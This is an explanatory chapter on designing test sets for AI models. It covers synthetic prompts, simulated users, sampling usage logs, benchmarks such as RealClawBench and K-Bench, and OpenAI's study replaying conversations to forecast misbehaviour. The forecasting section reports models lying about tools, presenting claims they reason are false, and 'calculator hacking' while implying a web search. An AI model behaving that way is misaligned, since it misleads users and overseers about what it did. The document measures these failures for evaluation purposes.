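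A missing dimension is harder to notice than a missing category, because every prompt still fits somewhere in the taxonomy. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked three leading models for advice on health and money and had another model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, the rating model gave the answers an average of about 5 (safe). Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it gave the same answers an average of about 3 (somewhat unsafe). No human experts checked these ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared for all three models and both subjects.

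Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to the prompts, chosen either because users said they would disclose them or because professionals thought them relevant to safety. Neither set of details fully closed the gap in ratings. For the clinic's evaluator, vulnerability should therefore probably be one of the dimensions, and graders need to see the patient's circumstances even when the message doesn't mention them.

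A taxonomy also doesn't show how common each type of message is. The evaluator sets a quota of 20 prompts because she wants to study a cell, not because of how many patients send such messages. If she later learns the true shares from a log or a survey, she can use them as weights, as in the calculation that recovered 3.16% from the equal set. But that calculation depends on the prompts within each type being typical of it, and prompts written to order may not be.

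Writing a set number of prompts for each category in a taxonomy is equivalent to what pollsters call quota sampling, in which interviewers must reach a set number of people in each group but can choose which ones. Builders often call it stratified sampling, but that also requires random selection within each stratum from a list of real messages. A nurse who writes 100 emergency messages has no such list, and the messages she might have written have no known chance of selection.

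The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose 75% of real emergency messages describe the problem clearly, and the assistant gets 8% of them wrong. The other 25% are vague, and it gets 56% of those wrong. This gives the 20% error rate for emergencies in the running example. The nurse, who knows what an emergency looks like, writes 90 clear messages and 10 vague ones. The expected error rate on her set is 12.8%, more than a third too low. Weighting emergencies by their 3% share of all messages doesn't correct this, because the problem is the mix of clear and vague messages within the emergency cell. If the prompts written for the other three types understated their error rates by the same proportion, the weighted estimate for the whole domain would be about 2.0% instead of 3.16%.

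Splitting the cell into clear and vague emergencies would fix this example if the evaluator knew the 75:25 split. But messages will always differ in other ways she hasn't thought of, such as spelling, length, or whether the patient mentions the main problem first. On average, a random sample of real messages matches the full set in all these ways.

### Generating prompts with a language model

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so many builders use a language model. They usually choose seed material, generate prompts from it, filter out bad ones, remove duplicates, and have people review the result.

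*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of building tests for models in teaching, dietary advice and caregiving, where ready-made exam questions are scarce. The source texts were a book on teaching, the official US dietary guidelines and a guide to stroke recovery. A model extracted recommended practices from them and tagged each with who should do what, when, where and why. The procedure discarded practices that had fewer than four of these five elements or shared more than two with another practice. Experts then checked the rest.

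Next, GPT-4o-mini wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow one of the practices, without naming the practice. Each scenario had an invented character, such as a new college instructor with a large class. Automatic rules removed scenarios that were duplicated, unrealistic, or the wrong length, or that gave away the answer. About 5,000 scenarios remained in each field, and the model turned each into four multiple-choice questions, for about 20,000 per field. Three experts reviewed 50 randomly chosen scenarios from each field and found 96% of them acceptable.

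Each step can change what the set represents. The seeds determine the topics. ClimaQA, for example, leaves out climate policy because its seeds were textbooks. A guideline lists what experts recommend, which may differ a lot from what clients ask about. Filters can remove part of the domain along with the bad prompts. Six of the 42 teaching practices never produced a scenario that passed the automatic checks, so the benchmark doesn't cover them. Chen and colleagues also excluded ten caregiving practices, partly because they considered it too risky to generate scenarios from them, but those could be the situations where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

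A large number of prompts can also make a set seem to cover more than it does. The 20,000 teaching questions come from 36 practices, or more than 550 per practice on average. Questions with a common source form a *cluster*, and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. If a model doesn't understand one practice, it may miss hundreds of questions, and another thousand built on the same practice would add little information. Removing duplicates helps only partly, because exact-match checks miss scenarios that tell the same story in different words.

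Human review catches flaws in individual prompts. If 4% of scenarios are unacceptable, a set of 5,000 contains about 200 bad ones, which may be tolerable. But reviewers who look at scenarios one at a time can't tell whether the mix is right. Every message in a set could plausibly come from a patient, and the set could still contain far too many messages that are polite, complete and well spelled.

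### Simulated users

The same problem arises when a language model plays the user throughout a conversation. Evaluators use these *user simulators* because a fixed list of messages can't respond to what the assistant says. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users from the WildChat collection.

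The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. For each one, a model summarised the user's goal, and a simulator generated the user's side of a new conversation with the same goal. Another model then described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers converted these descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

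This gives two distributions: P(c), the share of real conversations in group c, and Q(c), the share of simulated ones. The main measure of the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Slinko and colleagues also used:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) log[P(c)/M(c)]

The divergence rises when simulators leave out behavior that real users show or add behavior that real users rarely show. Two samples of real users would also differ, so to get a realistic lower bound on the divergence, Mehri and colleagues compared the real conversations with others in which different people had similar goals.

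| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained to simulate users) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to simulate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The best simulator's divergence was about nine times the lower bound for coding and about 20 times for writing. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlap with the test conversations. Larger models were not consistently better. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike orders and added too many greetings, thanks and friendly remarks.

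Simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much smaller than any simulator's distance from real users. Getting the same error rate with two simulators is therefore not evidence that either is realistic. Mixing simulators helped a little if they behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together reached a divergence of 0.226 for coding and 0.459 for writing, still far from the lower bound.

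The ranking of simulators is more reliable than the exact distances. The ranking changed little when the researchers computed the vectors or formed the groups differently, but the gaps became small when they compared the raw text of the conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which seems right, since each pair of conversations had the same goal. Part of the measured gap may also come from the assistant, because WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models while the simulators talked to a Qwen model. People might have behaved differently with the Qwen model too.

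In another respect, the test made simulation easier. Every simulator received goals taken from real conversations, so the mix of goals was right from the start. An evaluator who also has to invent the goals, as the clinic's must before launch, could produce prompts that are less like those of her real users.

A different behaviour pattern doesn't necessarily produce a different error rate, and Mehri and colleagues didn't test whether it does. The nearest evidence comes from training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was a model told to play a user, the assistant's scores in simulated conversations kept rising, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time,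 no better than chance. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised the preference rate to 58%.

Similarly, an evaluator who measures an update with a role-playing simulator may see an improvement that patients won't notice. Using real messages where she has them should help. In an automated test by Suh and colleagues, the assistant did better when each simulated conversation had opened with a real user's first message, although the fine-tuned simulator still gave the best results.

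### When synthetic prompts are worth using

Despite these biases, an evaluator sometimes has no better option. She has no users to sample before launch, and privacy rules may later prevent her from showing users' messages to outside graders or publishing them. AILuminate's developers thought using real prompts was almost impossible because of privacy requirements and the nature of the requests. Bedi and colleagues kept 14 of MedHELM's 37 datasets private, partly because of privacy concerns.

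Some cells also stay nearly empty even with a large log. If a tenth of the clinic's messages are in Spanish, and emergencies are as common in Spanish as in English, a quarter's 10,000 messages will include about 30 Spanish emergencies, too few to examine separately how the assistant handles strokes, allergic reactions and suicidal thoughts. The evaluator can have Spanish-speaking nurses write more, or generate more and have the nurses correct them. These messages can reveal serious failures, but the assistant's error rate on them is much weaker evidence of its error rate on real messages.

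She can get some idea of the bias by comparing real and synthetic prompts in cells where she has plenty of both. If the assistant gets 4% of real medication questions wrong but only 1% of the generated ones, the generated questions are too easy, and those in cells with few real prompts may be too. To make this comparison, she has to record where each prompt came from. MLCommons required its suppliers to record this, including whether a language model had written or translated any part of the prompt.

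The bias probably also varies with the type of request. In the automated test by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the basic role-playing simulator by 12.9 percentage points on creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. They suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve them, and less on how it deals with the user. If that holds for patients' messages, a generated request for the clinic's opening hours can reasonably replace a real one, but it is much riskier to generate a worried patient's account of their symptoms.

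## Sampling prompts from usage logs

Once the clinic's assistant is in use, the evaluator can take prompts from its *usage log*, the stored record of real users' interactions with the system, instead of imagining what patients ask. The log includes the misspellings and half-explained problems that prompt writers tend to leave out. But she can't copy 500 messages straight into a test. She has to drop or change some because of privacy rules, missing files and the need to grade the answers, and these are often the messages that are hard for the assistant.

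| Step | What the test loses | Likely effect on the measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and eligibility | People who decline, and messages outside the rules for inclusion | Too low if those messages are harder |
| Removal of personal data | Messages that depend on private details | Too low, because complicated cases go first |
| Folding retries into one request | Repeated attempts | Too low if the repeats follow failures |
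| Random draw | Some rare requests, by chance | No bias |
| Reconstruction of files and tools | Requests whose files or services are unavailable | Usually too low |
| Rewriting | Vagueness | Too low |
| Grading | Requests with no clear test of success | Either direction |
| Release | Requests too private to publish | Too low if those requests are harder |

### Consent, personal data and retries

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. It ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which probably affected who used it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat's users resembled Bing Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Much of the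 later traffic in an expanded version of WildChat came from programs that repeatedly sent the same template, so an evaluator also needs to decide whether to include automated messages.

People may ask different things when they know others will read their messages. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, reports that users are often reluctant to submit confidential or work-related questions, and that it has little data on law and healthcare. *ShareChat* has a related problem because it collects conversations users chose to share, probably the ones they considered appropriate or valuable.

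Suppose the patients who send 30% of the clinic's messages refuse to let the network use their messages for testing. The assistant gets 4.7% of their messages wrong, compared with 2.5% of everyone else's. The domain error rate is 3.16%, but the evaluator's estimate will centre on 2.5%. Drawing more messages from the patients who agreed won't reduce this bias.

Removing personal data takes more than deleting names. WildChat's builders used software to strip names, phone numbers and other identifiers in at least ten languages, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found deeply personal disclosures in the dataset. A patient who writes that she is the only midwife in her village has identified herself without giving a name. An evaluator who drops such messages will lose many complicated medical histories, but one who deletes only the identifying details may remove a fact that the answer depends on,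 such as the date of an operation.

But she should replace each patient's identity with a code so that she can tell which messages came from the same person. *RAW* (2026) points out that linking messages this way is impossible with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of a million chats, because the release has no user identifiers.

Log entries don't always correspond to separate requests. Each WildChat entry contained the whole conversation so far, and Zhao and colleagues had to link 2.7 million entries into 1.05 million conversations. Sampling the raw entries would have made long conversations more likely to be selected.

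The evaluator should count one request when the clinic's app resends a message after losing its connection, but two when a patient rewords a question because the first answer was useless. Suppose half of the 316 errors per 10,000 messages came from patients repeating a question that had already failed. Counting those repeats as part of the original requests would lower the measured rate from 3.16% to 1.6%. The lower figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of distinct requests that fail, but it is no longer the domain error rate.

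### From 110,170 sessions to 281 tasks

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied all these steps to a log and counted the requests lost. The benchmark, released in June 2026, tests AI agents on requests that employees of one organisation had made to OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands.

| Stage | Number left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 450,766 | |
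| Sessions | 110,170 | Repeated records of a session, and sessions with only boilerplate |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Sessions in which the agent had no tools |
| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Scheduled jobs and other automated messages |
| High-quality pool | 6,995 | Unclear requests, duplicates, greetings, and messages containing secrets |
| Checkable pool | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no final state that a program could check |
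| Candidate tasks | 414 | Sessions that the researchers did not turn into tasks |
| Final tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or unreproducible tasks |

The benchmark has one task for every 271 sessions with tools. Its small size is less worrying than its filtering, since a random sample could be just as small. The quality filter removed 83% of the cleaned sessions, including those with no clear request, and vague requests are probably harder for an agent. The next filter removed failed sessions that left nothing to check. Both filters are likely to make the agents' measured error rate too low.

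Lv and colleagues sampled candidate requests from the cleaned sessions before applying the quality filter, so that filtering could not change the target mix unnoticed. This lets them set the number of tasks in each category based on real traffic. The mix within a category can still change, because the filter removes vague requests. With a simple random draw, sampling before filtering leaves the same mix of requests, on average, as sampling after it.

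Lv and colleagues gave common categories their natural share and rare ones a guaranteed minimum. The clinic's evaluator might do the same by raising emergencies from 15 to 50 in a set that otherwise has 300 administration, 125 medication and 60 symptom messages. This would give her enough emergencies to examine, but the unweighted error rate would rise from 3.16% to 4.26%. Lv and colleagues define a score that corrects for this by weighting each category by its share of the log, just as the evaluator could recover 3.16% from her set with equal numbers from each category. RealClawBench's leaderboard nevertheless ranks models by the unweighted average. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 65.8%, which is its pass rate on the 281 tasks rather than an estimate for the log.

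To make the tasks repeatable, the researchers rebuilt the files each session had started with and replaced private services with stand-ins where they could. They rejected tasks that still needed a private service. They also rewrote each request to make sense on its own. One released task is to make an animation about calculus, with the output path, seven named scenes and the picture size all specified. The rewriting rules forbid hints, but an agent given such precise instructions has less need to work out what the user meant.

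Programs then grade the results, so Lv and colleagues removed tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. In one repair task, some models made the right change but failed because they didn't print a required confirmation.

*REAP* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a coding assistant and keeps developers' messages verbatim. But it includes a request only if a code change followed it and there are tests that fail without that change and pass with it. This excludes requests for explanations and requests that the developer abandoned.

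### Measuring the match

To check whether their filters had distorted the mix of requests, Lv and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap), the measure that Mehri and colleagues applied to simulated users, with logarithms to base 2. Suppose half of the clinic's messages are short and half are long, but three quarters of the messages in a test set are short. The calculation is:

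- Log: P = (0.50, 0.50)
- Test set: Q = (0.75, 0.25)
- Average: M = (0.625, 0.375)
- KL(P‖M) = 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.625) + 0.50 log₂(0.50/0.375) ≈ 0.047
- KL(Q‖M) = 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.625) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.375) ≈ 0.051
- Divergence = ½(0.047 + 0.051) ≈ 0.049

Even a divergence of 0.049 can meaningfully change the measured error rate. If the assistant gets 2% of short messages and 10% of long ones wrong, its error rate is 6% on the log but 4% on the test set.

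RealClawBench's final tasks diverge from the 76,155 sessions by 0.0294 on task type, 0.0232 on the number of user messages, 0.0448 on the tools available and 0.0233 on the number of tool calls. The largest figure is close to the divergence in the clinic example. Chance alone doesn't explain the task-type figure, since a random draw of 281 tasks from five types would diverge from its source by only about 0.003 on average. Nearly half of the sessions were automated messages that the next stage removed, but the final tasks diverge from the cleaned sessions by similar amounts, at most 0.0389.

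Lv and colleagues also report a divergence of 0.146 between the same tasks and the same sessions. It is higher than the 0.0294 because that figure uses the benchmark's own five task types, while the 0.146 uses a shared set of categories that they needed to compare RealClawBench with other benchmarks. A divergence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the categories, and merging categories can never raise it. On the shared categories, about 27% of the tasks would have to change category to match the log, but RealClawBench was still the closest to the log of the benchmarks they compared. The next closest scored 0.283, and SWE-bench, which uses recorded software issues, scored 0.615.

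None of the 281 tasks came from a later part of the log, so comparing them with it is a stronger check. On the shared categories, the tasks' divergence from the 11,638 later sessions with tools was 0.120, slightly lower than from the original sessions, so the match isn't just a result of comparing tasks with their own source. GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 new tasks from the later period, but each task accounts for almost three percentage points of the score, so that could easily be chance.

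None of these comparisons shows that the tasks are as hard as the original requests. Suppose half of the clinic's medication questions ask for a fact that a program can check, and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong. The other half call for judgement, and it gets 7% of those wrong. If the evaluator keeps only the checkable questions and medication still makes up 25% of the test, the divergence on message type is zero, but she measures a medication error rate of 1% instead of 4%. RealClawBench could have the same problem, because it removed the tasks that a program couldn't grade, and nobody knows how agents would have done on them.

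### Keeping requests as users wrote them

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (August 2026) built *K-Bench* from sessions on a web application run by their employer, K-Dense. Scientists use the application to send requests and files to an AI agent. From about 18,000 sessions, they drew 200 uniformly at random. They kept the user's first message word for word, with its attachments, and discarded the later messages. Nine models then worked on the requests, and three language-model judges graded the results.

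Of the requests that the researchers kept, 70% came with at least one file, and these were much less likely to succeed. A majority of judges called 35.6% of runs with files fully successful, compared with 50.7% of runs without files. Leaving out requests with files to avoid the trouble of storing them would have raised the overall success rate from 40% to about 51%.

Grading is the weak point of this design. The requests have no reference answers, and no human scored the runs. The strictest judge rated 22.2% of runs fully successful, while the most lenient rated 48.9% fully successful. K-Bench is therefore much better evidence of which requests scientists send than of how often models fail on them. The models also ran without K-Dense's databases and specialised instructions, so even perfect grading would not have measured the error rate of the company's own product.

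The clinic network probably couldn't copy the approach to privacy. K-Dense's terms of service allowed the research, but users didn't individually opt in, and the researchers sent the requests to nine outside providers without removing personal details. They haven't published the requests, which protects users but prevents other groups from using them to test new models.

The researchers also dropped every request that any of the nine models refused, so that all the models would have the same tasks. This left 178 of the 200 requests. Such a rule is most likely to remove sensitive requests. If each model independently has a 1% chance of refusing a request, the request has about a 91% chance of being kept. If the chance of refusal is 10%, as it might be when a patient asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, the chance of being kept is only 39% (0.9⁹). Comparing more models would remove still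 more of these requests.

A majority of judges called 75% of Claude Opus 5's runs on the 178 requests fully successful. If the 22 missing requests were included, the figure could be anywhere from 67% to 78%. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark provides no information about requests near a model's safety limits. The clinic's evaluator has only one assistant to test, so she can keep such messages and grade each refusal as right or wrong.

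### Real chats selected for difficulty

The error rate on a set of real messages won't match the real-world rate if the builder keeps mainly the hard ones. For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a million WildChat conversations, removed near-duplicates and those that were very short, very long, toxic or not in English, and kept one conversation per device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers excluded tasks that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, in roughly the original proportions of task categories, and human review reduced these to 1,024.

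Matching the categories doesn't undo the selection for difficulty. Suppose half of the clinic's messages of each type are so easy that the assistant never gets them wrong. If the evaluator drops them but keeps the proportions of the four types, her measured error rate doubles to 6.32%. WildBench's other filters may lower the measured error rate. About 47% of the messages in WildChat are not in English, and models may do worse on those. Long requests may also be harder, since all nine models in K-Bench did worse on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest. A WildBench score doesn't show which effect is larger.

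Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected prompts even more strictly for Arena-Hard. They sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics. They then had GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and discarded prompts with fewer than six. They also discarded topics with low average scores. Finally, they took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, so these topics count equally however many people ask about them.

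The researchers wanted to rank models, and the method works for that. They used it to select 250 hard prompts from WildChat and compared these with 250 random ones. Model rankings on the hard prompts correlated at 0.915 with rankings by human voters, compared with 0.455 for the random prompts. Easy prompts are of little use for ranking because most models answer them well, but they matter for an error rate because users send so many of them. Arena-Hard also scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, so its result isn't an error rate.

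### Requests that no log contains

Even a perfect sample of a log covers only what people have already asked the system. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) argues that logs reflect active, frequent users and show little about what other people would need. Some of the clinic's patients may prefer to phone, and as long as they do, their questions are outside the assistant's deployment domain and the evaluator can ignore them. If the network closes its phone line, their questions will enter the domain all at once.

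New users can change the mix of requests considerably. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that simple fact lookup fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Individual users' habits changed little, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

Logs also leave out requests that people have stopped making. If the clinic's old assistant couldn't interpret photographs, patients with rashes may have tried it once and then gone back to the phone. Last quarter's log would contain almost no photographs, and the evaluator could easily conclude that patients don't want to send them. Testing a new model by replaying production conversations, as OpenAI does, leaves the same gap.

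The evidence for this kind of adaptation is indirect. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions. People whose early phrasing was more varied used the service for longer, so a log will contain more of their messages. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed again. The study measured how people phrased requests, not which requests they abandoned, and it can't establish causes, but it suggests that the prompts in a log depend partly on the system that answered them.

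A new capability can lead people to use a model in new ways. Lin and colleagues attribute the long prompts in WildChat partly to GPT-4-Turbo, which could accept far more text than earlier models. A log from before its release would have contained few such prompts. Suppose the clinic's assistant gets a new model that can read photographs, and messages with photographs grow to 5% of the total. If the assistant gets 20% of those messages wrong and does as well as before on the rest, its domain error rate will be 4.0%, but a test drawn from the old log will still give 3.16%.

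*Attention to Non-Adopters* recommends giving more weight to infrequent users and involving people who don't use chatbots at all. Extra weight helps only if infrequent users resemble the people missing from the logs, and it can't add a kind of request that nobody sent, such as one with a photograph. The evaluator needs other sources for those requests, such as the clinic's phone records or the receptionists who hear what patients ask for when they don't use the app.

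## Testing whether replayed logs predict failure rates after release

A test set can closely match last quarter's log and still predict next quarter's error rate poorly. Lv and colleagues compared their tasks with a later part of the log, but only on the mix of requests. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check on error rates. The researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models to forecast how often those models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with how often they did after release.

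### How deployment simulation works

The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the prefix, which ends with that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply to each prefix, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
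4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading procedures to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

If the clinic network wanted to change the model behind its assistant in April, the evaluator could draw 10,000 messages from January to March and have the new model answer them. If her grader marked 250 answers wrong, she would forecast an error rate of 2.5%. In May she would grade a random sample of April's real answers in the same way.

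The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model, so the simulation misses how the new model's behavior, such as asking more questions, would change the course of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### What the study covered

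The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure, of which eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonest or unhelpful behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The categories did not include honest mistakes, so the study did not test forecasts of the full error rate in a domain.

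Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. They applied these exclusions to both the replayed traffic and the real traffic used to check the forecasts. A good match between the forecasts and the real traffic therefore can't show that the forecasts hold for the excluded groups and traffic, and K-Bench's results suggest that requests with files are harder.

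OpenAI evaluated its own method on its own models, with another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some of the grader's mistakes. If the clinic's grader overlooks half of all errors, an assistant with a true error rate of 4% will appear to have a 2% error rate both in the replay and after release. The forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

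The researchers preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) their hypotheses, scoring rule and forecasts for GPT-5.4, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method can distinguish common failures from rare ones. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy, because doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged, and repeating the previous release's rates might also produce a high one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would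 be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included both striking successes and large misses. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues report:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts as true while its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
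| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. But it also predicted a fall in *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate rose instead, to 21 times the forecast.

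#### Against deliberately difficult prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The set covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Over the three releases, the actual rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

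Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so they could not predict a change in either direction. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a gap that could easily be chance. It is still fair to count the extremism misses, because a test that can't detect a change predicts poorly.

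The difficult prompts also predicted the size of some rates less accurately. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero. Williams and colleagues converted this into a forecast of 0.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 in real use. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A model can improve on the prompts that earlier models failed without improving much elsewhere. The conversion may also have contributed to the error, since it relied on a line fitted to only three earlier models in each category.

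#### Against last time's rates

A simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. To compare it with the simulation, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

Loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies graded, and K is the number that showed the failure. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A test of whether the simulation was better overall did not support that conclusion (p-value = 0.66).

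The average depends heavily on common failures. Forecasting half the true rate is penalised about ten times as heavily when the true rate is 300 in 100,000 as when it is 30. The average would favour the simulation if we removed the category in which the model presents claims as true against its own reasoning, while removing lies about tools would make the simulation look much worse. Twenty categories with such unequal influence are not enough to show which forecast is generally better.

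Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation won in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. But this comparison favours the simulation because it selects the categories in which the "no change" forecast is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before release which categories those are.

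The researchers' revisions also changed the test results. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two mistakes that had each made the simulation look better than it was.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against last time's rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
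| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly predicted failure rates better than the previous rates did. Its advantage over the difficult prompts is more convincing, but Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. For the clinic's evaluator, last quarter's measured error rate is therefore a serious alternative to simulation when a new model differs little from the old one, though it can't predict a failure that only the new model has.

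Calculator hacking was one such failure when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about. Their search of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculate that the sample was large enough to reveal any kind with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times.

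### Mismatched environments and mismatched prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Those prefixes came from the right period and model, so any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from the setup.

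Suppose the clinic's new assistant gets 4% of April's messages wrong in real use, 2% wrong when the evaluator replays April's messages, and 3% wrong when she replays last quarter's.

| Comparison | Rates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: April replay against April's real answers | 2% and 4% | 2 times too low |
| Prefixes: last quarter's replay against April's replay | 3% and 2% | 1.5 times too high |
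| Whole forecast: last quarter's replay against April's real answers | 3% and 4% | 1.33 times too low |

The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast makes the simulation look more accurate than it is. For example, the test copy of the appointment system might always respond, while the real one sometimes times out and leaves the assistant to guess.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between how their software generated the test replies and how the real product generates replies, which they have since fixed. Failures that involve tools are probably especially sensitive to such differences, because the model's behaviour depends on what the tools return.

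The small prefix error is encouraging for anyone who samples from logs, but it comes from successive models in one product. Williams and colleagues warn that it may not stay small if a new model can do something quite different, such as read patients' photographs.

For the typical category, failure rates also varied more from week to week within one deployment, while the model stayed the same, than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

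OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, compares two replays of GPT-5.5's conversations, one with GPT-5.5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the replay setup halves every measured rate for both models, the ratio between their rates is still correct. The report predicts, for example, that the new model will produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from roughly 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

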